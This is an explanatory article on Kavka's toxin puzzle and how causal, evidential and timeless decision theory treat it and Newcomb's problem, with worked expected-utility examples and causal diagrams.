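# Timeless decision theory and Kavka's toxin puzzle: does drinking require time-neutral preferences?

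## The toxin puzzle and the decision theories it tests

Kavka's toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action and in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to earn the money, which reaches your bank before the time to drink. Gregory Kavka (1983) argued in *The Toxin Puzzle* that a rational person would find it impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to form this intention.

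Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, tells its followers to choose as if they were fixing the output of the computation they are running. Peter McCluskey (2019), in *Time Biases*, a review of Meghan Sullivan's book of that name, described a follower of TDT as someone who goes through with a commitment to drink. He also wrote that the theory assumes time-neutrality, which means giving a benefit or harm the same weight whenever in your life it falls, or else a discount rate low enough to come close to that. (A discount rate is the rate at which the weight of a benefit or harm falls with its distance in time.)

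### The offer and its timetable

The order of events matters more than anything else in the story.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| This evening | You sign the agreement |
| Midnight | A brain scanner detects whether you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon |
| By 10 a.m. | The million is in your account or it is not, and you know which |
| Afternoon | You drink the toxin or leave it |
| Afterwards | If you drank, you are painfully ill for a day, with no lasting effects |

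Kavka removes the practical doubts by making you and your family experts. Your spouse, a biochemist, confirms what the toxin does, and your daughter, a lawyer, checks the billionaire's documents. You are a cognitive scientist who studied under the scanner's designer, and you have no doubt that the machine works. The agreement leaves you free to change your mind once you have the money.

If your plan at midnight is to collect the million and then pour the toxin away, you do not intend to drink it, and the scanner will find no such intention. Perhaps, then, you must really drink, which would be worth it for a million dollars. But the bank completes the transaction in the morning, and nothing you do in the afternoon can alter it. Suppose instead that you plan to form the intention tonight and change your mind after midnight. Kavka answers that a person with this plan at most intends to intend,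 because you cannot intend to drink while planning to change your mind before you do.

### The exits Kavka closes

Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests committing yourself in advance to drinking the toxin. You could make a promise to someone who would never release you from it. You could sign away everything you own, including the million, to the political party you like least if you don't drink, or hire a hitman to kill you in that case. Any of these would give you an ordinary reason to drink, and so an ordinary intention to drink. But the contract forbids them all, along with hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and arranging to forget the relevant facts.

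Pittard, in *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle*, divides the forbidden devices into those that would remove your option of not drinking and those that would change what you would lose by drinking or refusing. He also shows why the promise must be made to someone who would insist that you keep it. If you had promised your sister, then once you had the money she would not want you to be ill and would urge you not to drink the toxin. Pittard doubts that the promise would then justify drinking.

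Kavka allows that a promise to yourself could work if you were one of those strange people who never release themselves from such promises, but you are not. You then look for evidence that people who drink are the people who get paid, but your nephew, a private investigator, reports that nobody has received the offer before. In an alternative version, past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, you are gritting your teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin" over and over.

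### Why the intention is hard to form

Kavka's diagnosis starts from the view that intentions are dispositions to act and rest on reasons to act, which are features of the act or its possible consequences that the agent values. If an intention were instead a kind of inner performance or a command you gave yourself, you could produce it at midnight. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, roughly as follows.

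1. Whether you have won the million does not depend at all on what you do tomorrow afternoon.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink.
3. You will have a substantial reason not to drink, namely the pain.
4. You know all this tonight.
5. You cannot intend to do something if you believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
6. So you cannot intend to drink.
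7. So you cannot win the money.

This is surprising, since you are able to drink the toxin and would happily take a day's illness for a million dollars. As Kavka puts it, you have a million reasons to intend to drink and none to drink. Usually, your reasons for intending to do something are your reasons for doing it. You intend to catch the early train, for example, because you would gain something by catching it. In the toxin case, you get the money for the intention itself, even if you never drink. Levy adds that an intention can be rational, in the sense of being well worth having, even if you cannot form it. Assuming otherwise would beg the question against Kavka.

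When the reasons separate in this way, Kavka thinks you must go wrong somehow. You might drink for no reason, fail to form a very profitable intention, or lose your correct belief that drinking is unnecessary. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, illustrates the last case with a person who irrationally believes that actions can affect the past. She might sincerely intend to drink, and would have a far better chance of winning the million than someone who understood the problem.

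In a 1978 paper on deterrence, Kavka had found the same split between reasons to intend and reasons to act, but for conditional intentions. For example, the intention to retaliate against a nuclear attack may prevent one, although retaliating after an attack would only add to the destruction. The toxin puzzle extends the point to an unconditional intention.

Kavka ends by comparing intention with belief. Evidence limits what you can believe, and reasons for action limit what you can intend. A man offered a million dollars to believe that it is raining, while he looks out at a dry street, will want the belief but be no closer to having it. The comparison works only up to a point, because you control whether you drink, while he has no control over the weather. If you could find a good reason to drink, you could also intend to.

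Rudy-Hiller (2019) observes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers of action still disagree about which constraint on intention the puzzle brings out. For the decision theories, the important step is from (1), "drinking will not affect the money", to (2), "you will have no good reason to drink". This step holds only if the money could not give you a reason to drink unless it depended causally on your drinking. Theories of choice disagree about this condition.

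### Expected utility

Most decision theories rank acts by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Where S₁, S₂ and so on are the ways the world might be, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂) + …

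An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the words "if A" matter. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not he studies. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities to a version of the case. Passing is worth 1 to a student who has studied and 5 to one who has not, while failing is worth −8 to the first and −2 to the second. Not studying is therefore better whether he passes or fails. But if studying raises the chance of passing from 20% to 90%, the student should study, because studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

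Here studying both causes the higher chance of passing and is evidence of it. Problems arise when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophy. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor you have excellent reason to trust has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if they predicted you would one-box.

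| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In evidential decision theory (EDT), "P(S if A)" is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of S given that you do A. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, summarizes EDT as advice to take whichever action gives you the best news about the world. Suppose you are 95% confident in the predictor. Given that you one-box, the million is 95% likely to be there, so one-boxing is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. Given that you two-box, it is 5% likely to be there, so two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

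Under causal decision theory (CDT), only the effects of your act count. You cannot now affect the contents of the boxes, so you must assign the same probability, q, to the million being there whichever option you choose. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000 × q. Two-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × q + 1,000, which is more for every value of q, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

The textbook reports more than fifty years of argument over this, with no consensus in sight. One-boxers point out that people who leave the $1,000 behind nearly always go home with a million. Two-boxers reply that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted you to do well would signal to you to take both boxes, whatever she saw. On their view, one-boxers are rich because they faced a full box, not because they chose well.

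The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further concession that causal decision theorists can make. Before the prediction, a rational person might do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box, because that disposition would cause the predictor to fill the box. One-boxing itself would still be irrational when the time came to choose. This is nearly the same as Kavka's distinction between reasons to intend and reasons to act.

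### Why a causal decision theorist goes unpaid

In the toxin puzzle you face one calculation in the evening and a different one the next afternoon. Wapner models the evening calculation. Let M be the value of the million and T the cost of the illness, and assume that a person who intends to drink will drink. With a perfect scanner, intending to drink yields M − T and not intending to yields nothing, so you should intend to drink whenever T is less than M. The same advice holds when Wapner replaces the scanner with a much less accurate lie detector, which asks about your intention, recognises 90% of true statements and catches 80% of lies. With T set at 100,000, someone who intends to drink and says so can expect 0.9 × 1,000,000 − 100,000 = 800,000, while someone who doesn't intend to drink and lies about it can expect 200,000.

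CDT has no quarrel with this as an assessment of the intention, since having the intention at midnight causes the payment. The difficulty comes in the afternoon. With Wapner's figure for the illness, the outcomes then are these:

| | The million has arrived | It has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 900,000 | −100,000 |
| Do not drink | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Not drinking the toxin is better by 100,000 in both columns, just as two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both columns of Newcomb's table. Drinking cannot change which column you are in. A follower of CDT will therefore not drink, and if she knows how she makes decisions, she can predict this the evening before. Given Kavka's account of intention, she then cannot intend to drink. The scanner finds no intention at midnight and she ends up with 0, whereas someone who intended to drink and then drank would end up with 900,000. She would have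 paid beforehand for a hypnotist or a binding contract, but Kavka rules both out.

Spohn (2012) disagrees with this verdict. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, he argues that a causal decision theorist can justify both one-boxing and drinking the toxin if her model of the decision also represents how her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her actions. Standard CDT does not represent this.

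EDT does no better, even though it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. There, you choose without seeing into the opaque box. In Kavka's story, you know by 10 a.m. whether the money came, so drinking tells you nothing new about your bank balance, only that you are about to be ill. The nephew's report removes the other possible source of evidence, a record of drinkers who got paid.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss a case with the same structure, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if you are going to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a follower of CDT sees nothing to gain by paying. A follower of EDT already knows that she is safe, and would regard learning that she was $1,000 poorer as bad news. Neither can honestly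 say in the desert that she will pay, so the driver leaves them there.

Repeating the offer can make EDT and CDT diverge again. In a variant by Pittard, the billionaire tosses a coin. On heads he hands you the toxin, and on tails he pays you a million if and only if you would have drunk it on heads. If you expect many more tosses, EDT gives you a reason to drink now, because your choice today is evidence of what you would do on later tosses, and later payments depend on that. CDT, on the standard reading, still gives you no reason to drink. Kavka's original puzzle has only one offer, so it doesn't provide EDT's reason either.

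Does TDT give you a reason to drink that you can foresee at midnight and that still holds in the afternoon, when you have seen the money in your account? If so, does that reason depend on how you weigh the past, the present and the future?

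## How timeless decision theory chooses

CDT evaluates an act by what it causes, and EDT by what it indicates. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposed a third standard, which accounts for the fact that the computation by which you decide may run in more than one place. For example, a predictor who simulates you runs it before you do. Yudkowsky's 2009 blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the rule: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The rule also covers every copy and simulation of that computation.

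Yudkowsky uses "computation" to mean a calculation that is fully specified, including its inputs. For example, 678 × 987 is a computation, and it has the same result wherever anyone works it out. Multiplication in general is an algorithm, whose result depends on the numbers being multiplied.

### Two calculators

Imagine one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both machines, but you haven't done the multiplication yourself. Someone trustworthy tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You might reasonably give each answer a probability of 50% on each screen. But you are sure that the two screens will agree, so you would not give a probability of 25% to seeing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune, as you would if the displays were independent.

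The calculators are a problem for causal diagrams, a tool that Yudkowsky takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In one example, the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, and each of these affects whether the path is wet. If two nodes correlate and neither affects the other, they should have a common cause, and the correlation should disappear once you know the state of that cause. The calculators break this rule because you still expect their displays to match, even if they came from the same factory and you know everything about how it built them.

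To remedy this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. You can't observe this node directly, but you can learn its value from either screen or by doing the multiplication on paper.

He then treats decisions the same way. People's decisions have causes, which is why we can often predict them, so a diagram that shows your choice as uncaused is inaccurate. If someone else is running the computation that produces your choice, the diagram needs a node for its output, just as the calculators' diagram needs one for the product.

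### The procedure

A follower of TDT goes through these steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram of the situation.
2. Add a node for the output of the computation you are now running. Draw arrows from it to everything that depends on that output, including your own act and the result of any simulation of you.
3. Suppose that the output is one of your options, and work out what follows along the arrows.
4. Calculate the expected utility of the result.
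5. Repeat this for each of your other options, and return the option with the highest expected utility.

Step 3 uses an operation that Pearl devised for predicting the results of experiments. If you see that the path is wet, you should think it more likely that it has rained, but you learn nothing about the rain if you poured the water yourself. To represent the pouring, Pearl sets the node for the path to "wet" and deletes the arrows leading into it, so the change affects only things further along, such as slipperiness. He writes P(o | do(x)) for the probability of an outcome o when x is set in this way, and P(o | x) for the ordinary probability of o given that you observe x.

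The three theories differ only in which probability they use. Let a be an option and C the output of your computation, and let Σ mean a sum over all possible outcomes o.

- EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)
- CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)
- TDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(C = a)) × U(o)

| Theory | What you suppose | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | You learn that you do a | Only what is uncorrelated with doing a |
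| CDT | Something sets your physical act to a | Everything except the effects of that act |
| TDT | Your computation returns a | Everything except what depends on that output, wherever the computation runs |

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives a similar ordering, based on how much each theory has you change your current picture of the world to imagine an act. The changes are large in EDT, minimal in CDT, and somewhere in between in functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT.

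Before the surgery, a follower of TDT also accounts for what she knows about the starting state of her computation. Yudkowsky compares this to how upbringing and education settle which person is making a decision but leave the decision up to that person.

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gives formulas for EDT and CDT but describes the core of TDT's procedure only in words. He postponed the full formal algorithm because he wanted to add steps related to Richard Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability (roughly, that you should still prefer an option when you suppose you have decided on it). The TDT formula above simplifies one in the blog post. Alex Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, later formulated all three theories as algorithms that take a causal network and return an action. MIRI, the research institute that published Yudkowsky's paper, describes Altair's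 formulation as more succinct and more precise.

Drawing the diagram is the least developed step. Yudkowsky admits in the blog post that he has no complete method for drawing it when computations depend on one another, or reason about one another without exact simulation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) identifies a similar gap in FDT. Without something like a formal theory of logical causality, nobody can say how FDT's followers could find out what they need to know, even in principle. The gap matters less in philosophers' puzzles, because the diagram can usually be drawn from the story.

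### Newcomb's problem in the diagram

Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem features Andy, whose mind runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., puts the copy in a simulation of the room with the boxes, and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. The important arrows are these:

- output of Andy's computation → the copy's choice → contents of the opaque box → Andy's winnings
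- output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice at 8 a.m. → Andy's winnings

If the output is "one-box", the copy one-boxes, the predictor fills the box, and Andy takes it and wins $1,000,000. If the output is "two-box", the copy two-boxes, the predictor leaves the box empty, and Andy wins $1,000. The computation therefore returns "one-box", both in the simulation and in the room.

A follower of CDT instead performs the surgery on Andy's choice at 8 a.m., which leaves the contents of the box unchanged and so favors two-boxing. Yudkowsky objects that she is picturing a world in which Andy and his copy run the same computation and get different results, as if 678 × 987 equaled 669,186 in one place and 669,168 in another. He also objects that she correctly infers the contents of the box from other people's choices but treats her own choice as if it had no causes.

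A predictor need not simulate Andy exactly. It could leave out the paint on the walls if the paint makes no difference to what Andy decides, just as the young Gauss found the correct sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the predictor is reliable but fallible, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the output of Andy's computation to the prediction and gives it a probability. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000. Yudkowsky calls this use of the arrow somewhat ad hoc, because causal networks are not obviously suited to uncertainty about related pieces of mathematics.

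Andy might also doubt whether the predictor's computation matches his at all. Let m be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, suppose that the predictor fills the box with probability r whatever Andy would choose. Then the expected winnings are

- one-boxing: m × 1,000,000 + (1 − m) × r × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: 1,000 + (1 − m) × r × 1,000,000

The part containing r is the same in both lines, so one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 × m − $1,000. For example, if m and r are both 0.5, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. TDT recommends one-boxing whenever m is greater than 0.001. This threshold is low only because the $1,000 Andy gives up is small compared with the million. If the transparent box held $600,000, m would have to be greater than 0.6.

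### Newcomb's Soda

So far, TDT and EDT have given the same advice, but they disagree in a case Yudkowsky devised called Newcomb's Soda, which shows that TDT does more than act on correlations. In a clinical trial, a pseudo-random algorithm assigns you one of two sodas with equal probability. The chocolate soda gives you a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda gives you a strong desire for vanilla, but you can't detect the desire by introspection. You then choose one of the two ice creams. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda gets a million dollars after the trial, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Of previous subjects who chose chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

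For a follower of EDT, chocolate is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and vanilla is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000. These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, and EDT recommends chocolate for the same reason it recommends one-boxing.

The two problems differ in the TDT diagram because Newcomb's predictor responds to the output of your computation, while the algorithm that assigned the sodas did not. The diagram therefore has no arrow from that output to the soda. Whichever ice cream you suppose your computation selects, the probability that you drank the chocolate soda stays at 50%. Chocolate ice cream then has an expected value of 500,000 and vanilla 501,000, so a follower of TDT eats vanilla, as a follower of CDT would.

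But the diagram must also allow for the soda's influence on your choice. Yudkowsky describes a similar case in which a gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses and 99% of those who don't, while among other people the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum-chewers as a group still die far more often, because most of them carry the gene. In his diagram, the gene affects which computation a person runs, but not what a given computation returns. If everyone who decides as you do avoided gum, the carriers among them would avoid it too, so avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene.

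Ellery Eells defended EDT in the gum case by arguing that a person who notices a craving for gum already has the bad news about the gene, so chewing gum tells her nothing more. This argument doesn't apply to Newcomb's Soda, where there is no craving to notice. Eells extended the defence to people who cannot detect their own desires by letting them treat a tentative decision as evidence and then reconsider it. But he concluded that a follower of EDT who reasons this way would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and so would miss out on the million.

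Nozick suggested in 1993 that people mix the two older theories, giving some weight to evidence and some to causes. This could explain why someone would one-box, where the evidence favors one-boxing by nearly a million dollars, and still chew gum. It can't explain someone who one-boxes and eats vanilla, because the same sums are at stake in both problems. Yudkowsky put the two problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three chose to one-box and eat vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate, and the fourth chose to two-box and eat vanilla. Four friends are too few to show what most people would do, but their answers show that some people find TDT's combination natural.

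### Determining an outcome without changing it

Yudkowsky distinguishes "determining" from "changing" to explain how a choice at 8 a.m. can matter to a box that the predictor filled or left empty earlier. Something changes if it is different at two times, like an egg that is whole at 7 a.m. and broken at 8. The contents of the opaque box don't change after the prediction. Neither does your decision, if your computation is deterministic, since it was always going to return the same output. Your decision determines an outcome if the outcome depends on that output, even if the outcome is already in the past. Yudkowsky regards the future as equally fixed, and people don't usually conclude from this that their choices make no difference to it.

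Yudkowsky illustrates the point with Martin Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem. The box contains a slip of paper with a large number on it, and you win the million if the number is prime. You can't test whether it is. The predictor chose a prime if and only if they expected you to one-box. Gardner remarked that you cannot turn a composite number into a prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that you cannot change your own decision either, though the number still depends on what your computation returns.

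The diagram has no arrow from Andy's choice at 8 a.m. to the box, so there is no backward causation. Both depend on the output of the computation, just as both calculator screens depend on the product. When 669,186 appears in Mongolia, you know at once what the screen on Neptune shows, although no signal has passed between them. The physical influences all run forward in time, from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to the copy and to Andy an hour later. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* defines Newcomblike problems as those in which your decision can correlate with outside events without your act physically causing them. Yudkowsky warns against reading the added node as a physical cause, or as a claim that computations exist in a realm of their own. The node represents your uncertainty about a piece of logic, and that uncertainty happens to follow the same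 rules as uncertainty about causes.

So TDT requires you to suppose something impossible, though it does not require backward causation. To evaluate two-boxing, Andy has to imagine that a fixed computation returns something other than what it in fact returns. Yudkowsky accepts this, and holds that every option except the one you will take is logically impossible. But while you are deciding, you don't know which option you will take, so you can reason about all of them, as mathematicians could reason about Fermat's last theorem being false until someone proved it true. He criticizes CDT because its followers imagine worlds they could already see to be impossible.

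You can't learn from experience which theory is right about the options you don't take, because you only observe the result of the one you do. Yudkowsky suggests that a two-boxer try one-boxing once, out of curiosity, and see whether the box is empty. A causal decision theorist would prefer a test in which some force unknown to the predictor makes a two-boxer press the one-box button, in which case the two-boxer would get nothing. Each test relies on one theory's idea of "choosing otherwise", so its result favors that theory.

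Yudkowsky does identify one way CDT can produce a bad forecast about the option you actually take. Suppose the box was full in 63 of the last 100 games. A follower of CDT who has not yet worked out what she will do may think it 63% likely to be full this time, whatever she chooses. If she can combine two-boxing with a $100 side bet that pays five for one on a full box, she will do so and lose the bet. She can avoid this by predicting her own decision first, which will make her forecast correct. She can also accept that TDT involves no backward causation and still deny, consistently with the diagrams, that a purely logical dependence gives her a reason to act.

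### Decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky claims an advantage for TDT only on decision-determined problems, where the payoffs depend on what you decide, or would decide, and on nothing else about you. Newcomb's problem qualifies because its payoffs depend only on the predictor's response to the sort of choice you will make and on the choice itself. A decision here means what you end up doing, whatever you resolved earlier. Yudkowsky recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station, which the rabbi thought acceptable so long as he meant to buy petrol when he turned in and only then changed his mind. Yudkowsky assumes that such maneuvers do not fool the predictor.

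Yudkowsky calls a problem action-determined if the payoffs depend only on acts you have already performed. Nobody can do better on these problems than a follower of CDT, and TDT gives the same advice. The two theories give different advice when someone responds to what you are going to do.

The Alphabetical Box is neither kind of problem. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence that can read your thoughts will kill your daughter unless you choose between the boxes by taking whichever comes first in the alphabet. If you take box A because you have calculated that this will save her, she still dies, because you chose by calculation rather than by alphabetical order. Someone who always chooses alphabetically does better here than someone who weighs consequences, but Yudkowsky denies that this makes alphabetical choice more rational.

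Defenders of CDT have said much the same about Newcomb's problem, that the predictor rewards irrationality and penalizes rational people. Yudkowsky replies that Newcomb's predictor ignores how you reach your decision, and would fill the box even for someone who took only that box because the option came first alphabetically. He concedes that this is not quite true of Nozick's original version, in which the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

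A commenter on the blog post found a case in which a follower of TDT would rather have a different theory. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. You choose a program to play for you against TDT programs that have access to what their possible opponents are running. Each assigns equal probability to facing another TDT program or yours. If yours follows CDT, they average 2.5 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they cooperate. Your program defects and scores 6, while a TDT program would have scored only 5. Yudkowsky answered that this case falls outside the class because the other programs respond to how your program's decision depends on theirs, not just to what it decides.

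He does not count Parfit's hitchhiker as a pure case either. Some people blush more easily than others, and some wrongly believe they will pay, so a driver who judges by faces isn't responding only to whether the hitchhiker will pay.

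## Applying the theory to the toxin puzzle

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper does not cite Kavka, and others later applied TDT to the toxin puzzle. In 2010 a commenter on a blog post called *Kavka's toxin puzzle* noticed the puzzle's similarity to Newcomb's problem and linked to Yudkowsky's essay on Newcomb's problem. The earliest explicit application of TDT to the puzzle seems to be a parenthetical remark in Peter McCluskey's 2019 review. McCluskey makes the remark because Sullivan holds that our decisions shouldn't depend on where we are in time, yet seems to imply that drinking is irrational. He gives no diagram or figures.

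Spohn made a very similar argument earlier, presenting a first version of his case for drinking at a conference in 2003. Like Yudkowsky, he adds a node to the causal diagram for the decision, separate from the act. Commenters under Richard Kennaway's blog post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* quote a claim that Spohn discovered TDT's algorithm before Yudkowsky did, as a variant of CDT. However, Spohn's node stands for your state of mind at a particular time, while Yudkowsky's stands for the result of a computation, which has no date.

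### The calculation before you check your balance

In Kavka's version, you learn by 10 a.m. whether you were paid, which complicates the choice. In a simpler version, you still have not checked your account by the afternoon.

Let R be the reward and C the cost of the illness, in the same units. Let p be the chance that you get the money if your computation's output is "drink", and q the chance if its output is "refuse". Then TDT values the two outputs as follows:

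- drink: p × R − C
- refuse: q × R

TDT recommends drinking when (p − q) × R is greater than C. If R is 1,000,000 and C is 10,000, p must exceed q by more than 0.01.

| p | q | Value of "drink" | Value of "refuse" | TDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 990,000 | 0 | Drinking |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 890,000 | 200,000 | Drinking |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 590,000 | 580,000 | Drinking |
| 0.6 | 0.595 | 590,000 | 595,000 | Refusing |
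| 0.3 | 0.4 | 290,000 | 400,000 | Refusing |

The threshold is low because a day's illness is a small loss compared with a million dollars. If the illness is as bad as losing $100,000, as Wapner assumes, the gap would have to be more than 0.1.

A follower of CDT uses the same probability of payment in both lines, so she always finds drinking worse by C. A follower of EDT compares how likely drinkers and refusers are to have the money. As long as she doesn't know her balance, she agrees with TDT whenever those probabilities match p and q.

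### From the afternoon decision to the midnight scan

All of this assumes that the result of the scan depends on what you decide in the afternoon. Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice you will make. Kavka's scanner responds to an intention you have at midnight, and an intention to drink is not the same thing as drinking. To get p above q, the TDT diagram needs a path from the afternoon's output to the midnight reading. The most plausible path runs through your knowledge of yourself:

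output of your afternoon computation → your forecast at midnight of what you will do → your intention → the scanner's reading → the money

Your forecast depends on the afternoon's output in the same way that a calculation on paper depends on the product of 678 and 987, no matter which calculator later displays that product. This dependence involves no causation backward in time.

Kavka's own argument relies on the upper part of this path. He argues that you cannot intend to drink because you can already tell that you will refuse. Anyone who accepts this must accept that q is low for a person who knows herself well.

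It is harder to show that p is high. Rudy-Hiller compares several principles about what makes an intention impossible. For Kavka, the obstacle is your belief that you will have no good reason to act. For the philosopher Alfred Mele, it is the belief that you won't even try. Rudy-Hiller prefers the belief that you will have no motive that could explain your acting. These principles all concern what rules an intention out, so they bear on q. None implies that a person who is going to drink must already have the intention at midnight. She might still be undecided, or might doubt her own resolve.

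Still, none of these principles prevents a follower of TDT who expects to drink from forming the intention. She believes that she will have a good reason, that she will try, and that her reason will move her. The principles concern only what she believes, so she satisfies them even if TDT is wrong about what counts as a good reason. TDT's procedure supposes each output in turn. If the output is "drink", she foresees drinking and can form the intention, and if it is "refuse", she foresees refusing and cannot. Comparing the two cases doesn't presuppose either one, so the reasoning isn't circular, even though she expects to drink only if TDT recommends it and TDT recommends it only if her expectation affects the payment.

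Mele's example of Ted shows how much depends on the forecast that the agent will drink. A curse makes Ted drink any vial of toxin he comes across, and he can control only whether he does so intentionally. His intentions also last until he finds a sufficient reason to revoke them. Ted can win the million because he loses nothing by intending to do what he knows he will do anyway, and he will have no reason to drop the intention the next day. Yet he will never have a good reason to drink. Rudy-Hiller agrees that Ted's intention is possible and rational, but adds that Ted will have a motive, which explains his drinking without justifying it. A follower of TDT hopes to be as predictable as Ted without being forced to drink.

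Spohn secures the link differently. In one of his diagrams, you decide only when you stand in front of the toxin. The decision comes after the scan and cannot affect it, so you should refuse. In the other, you decide before midnight, and the resulting state of mind causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day. Ordinary causal reasoning then favors drinking, because deciding to drink gets you the money. Spohn uses "being decided" in a strong sense that includes refusing to reconsider.

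A commenter under Kennaway's post objects that Spohn assumes, without argument, that people can settle their later acts in advance. The commenter thinks a past resolution is only a suggestion to your later self, who still has to choose. Another commenter answers with a short program that stores a decision and returns it when the occasion comes, and the first replies that he was talking about humans. A follower of TDT can reconsider in the afternoon, as long as she reaches the answer she forecast at midnight, so TDT does not require a decision that resists reconsideration.

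### People who change their minds

People do sincerely intend things and then not do them. To allow for this, let a be the chance that you intend to drink at midnight if your afternoon output is "drink", and b the chance if it is "refuse". Let s be the chance that the scanner passes someone who has the intention, and f the chance that it passes someone who lacks it. Then

p − q = (a − b) × (s − f)

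A perfect scanner makes the second bracket equal to 1 but does not change the first. The comparison of 990,000 with 0 therefore requires both a perfect scanner and that everyone who would drink intends to at midnight and nobody else does. Suppose instead that the intention is present in 95% of cases where you would drink and 30% of cases where you would lose your resolve and refuse. With a perfect scanner, drinking is then worth 940,000 and refusing 300,000, so TDT still recommends drinking.

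People who intend to drink but refuse once they have the money do best, because they keep the million and stay well. You cannot plan to do this, because planning to refuse rules out intending to drink. But if someone has no idea at midnight what she will do in the afternoon, she is equally likely to have formed the intention whether she drinks or refuses, so a and b are equal and TDT gives her no reason to drink.

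Wapner's model leaves out changes of mind and concentrates on the detector. You can intend to drink or not, and you can state your intention truthfully or lie about it, so you have four options. With his imperfect lie detector and an illness that costs 100,000, they are worth the following:

| | State your intention truthfully | Lie about it |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink | 800,000 | 700,000 |
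| Do not intend to drink | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The lie in the top row is an odd strategy, in which you say that you won't drink and hope that the detector catches you. If you compare the best option in each row, intending to drink does better when the detector's accuracy rates for true statements and for lies add up to more than 1 plus the cost of the illness as a share of the reward. If the illness costs 10,000, a detector that is right slightly more than 50.5% of the time for both true statements and lies is enough. Wapner puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70% to 80%, so someone could try the offer with existing equipment, though he knew of no study that had.

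Wapner nevertheless calls the model a failure, because it recommends an intention that a rational person cannot form. He argues that when the day comes, you could have a reason to drink only if drinking affected your bank account retroactively, which is impossible. A follower of TDT agrees that retroactive effects are impossible, but denies that her reason to drink depends on them. Wapner's arithmetic cannot settle this disagreement, because it rests on the assumption that the intention can be formed.

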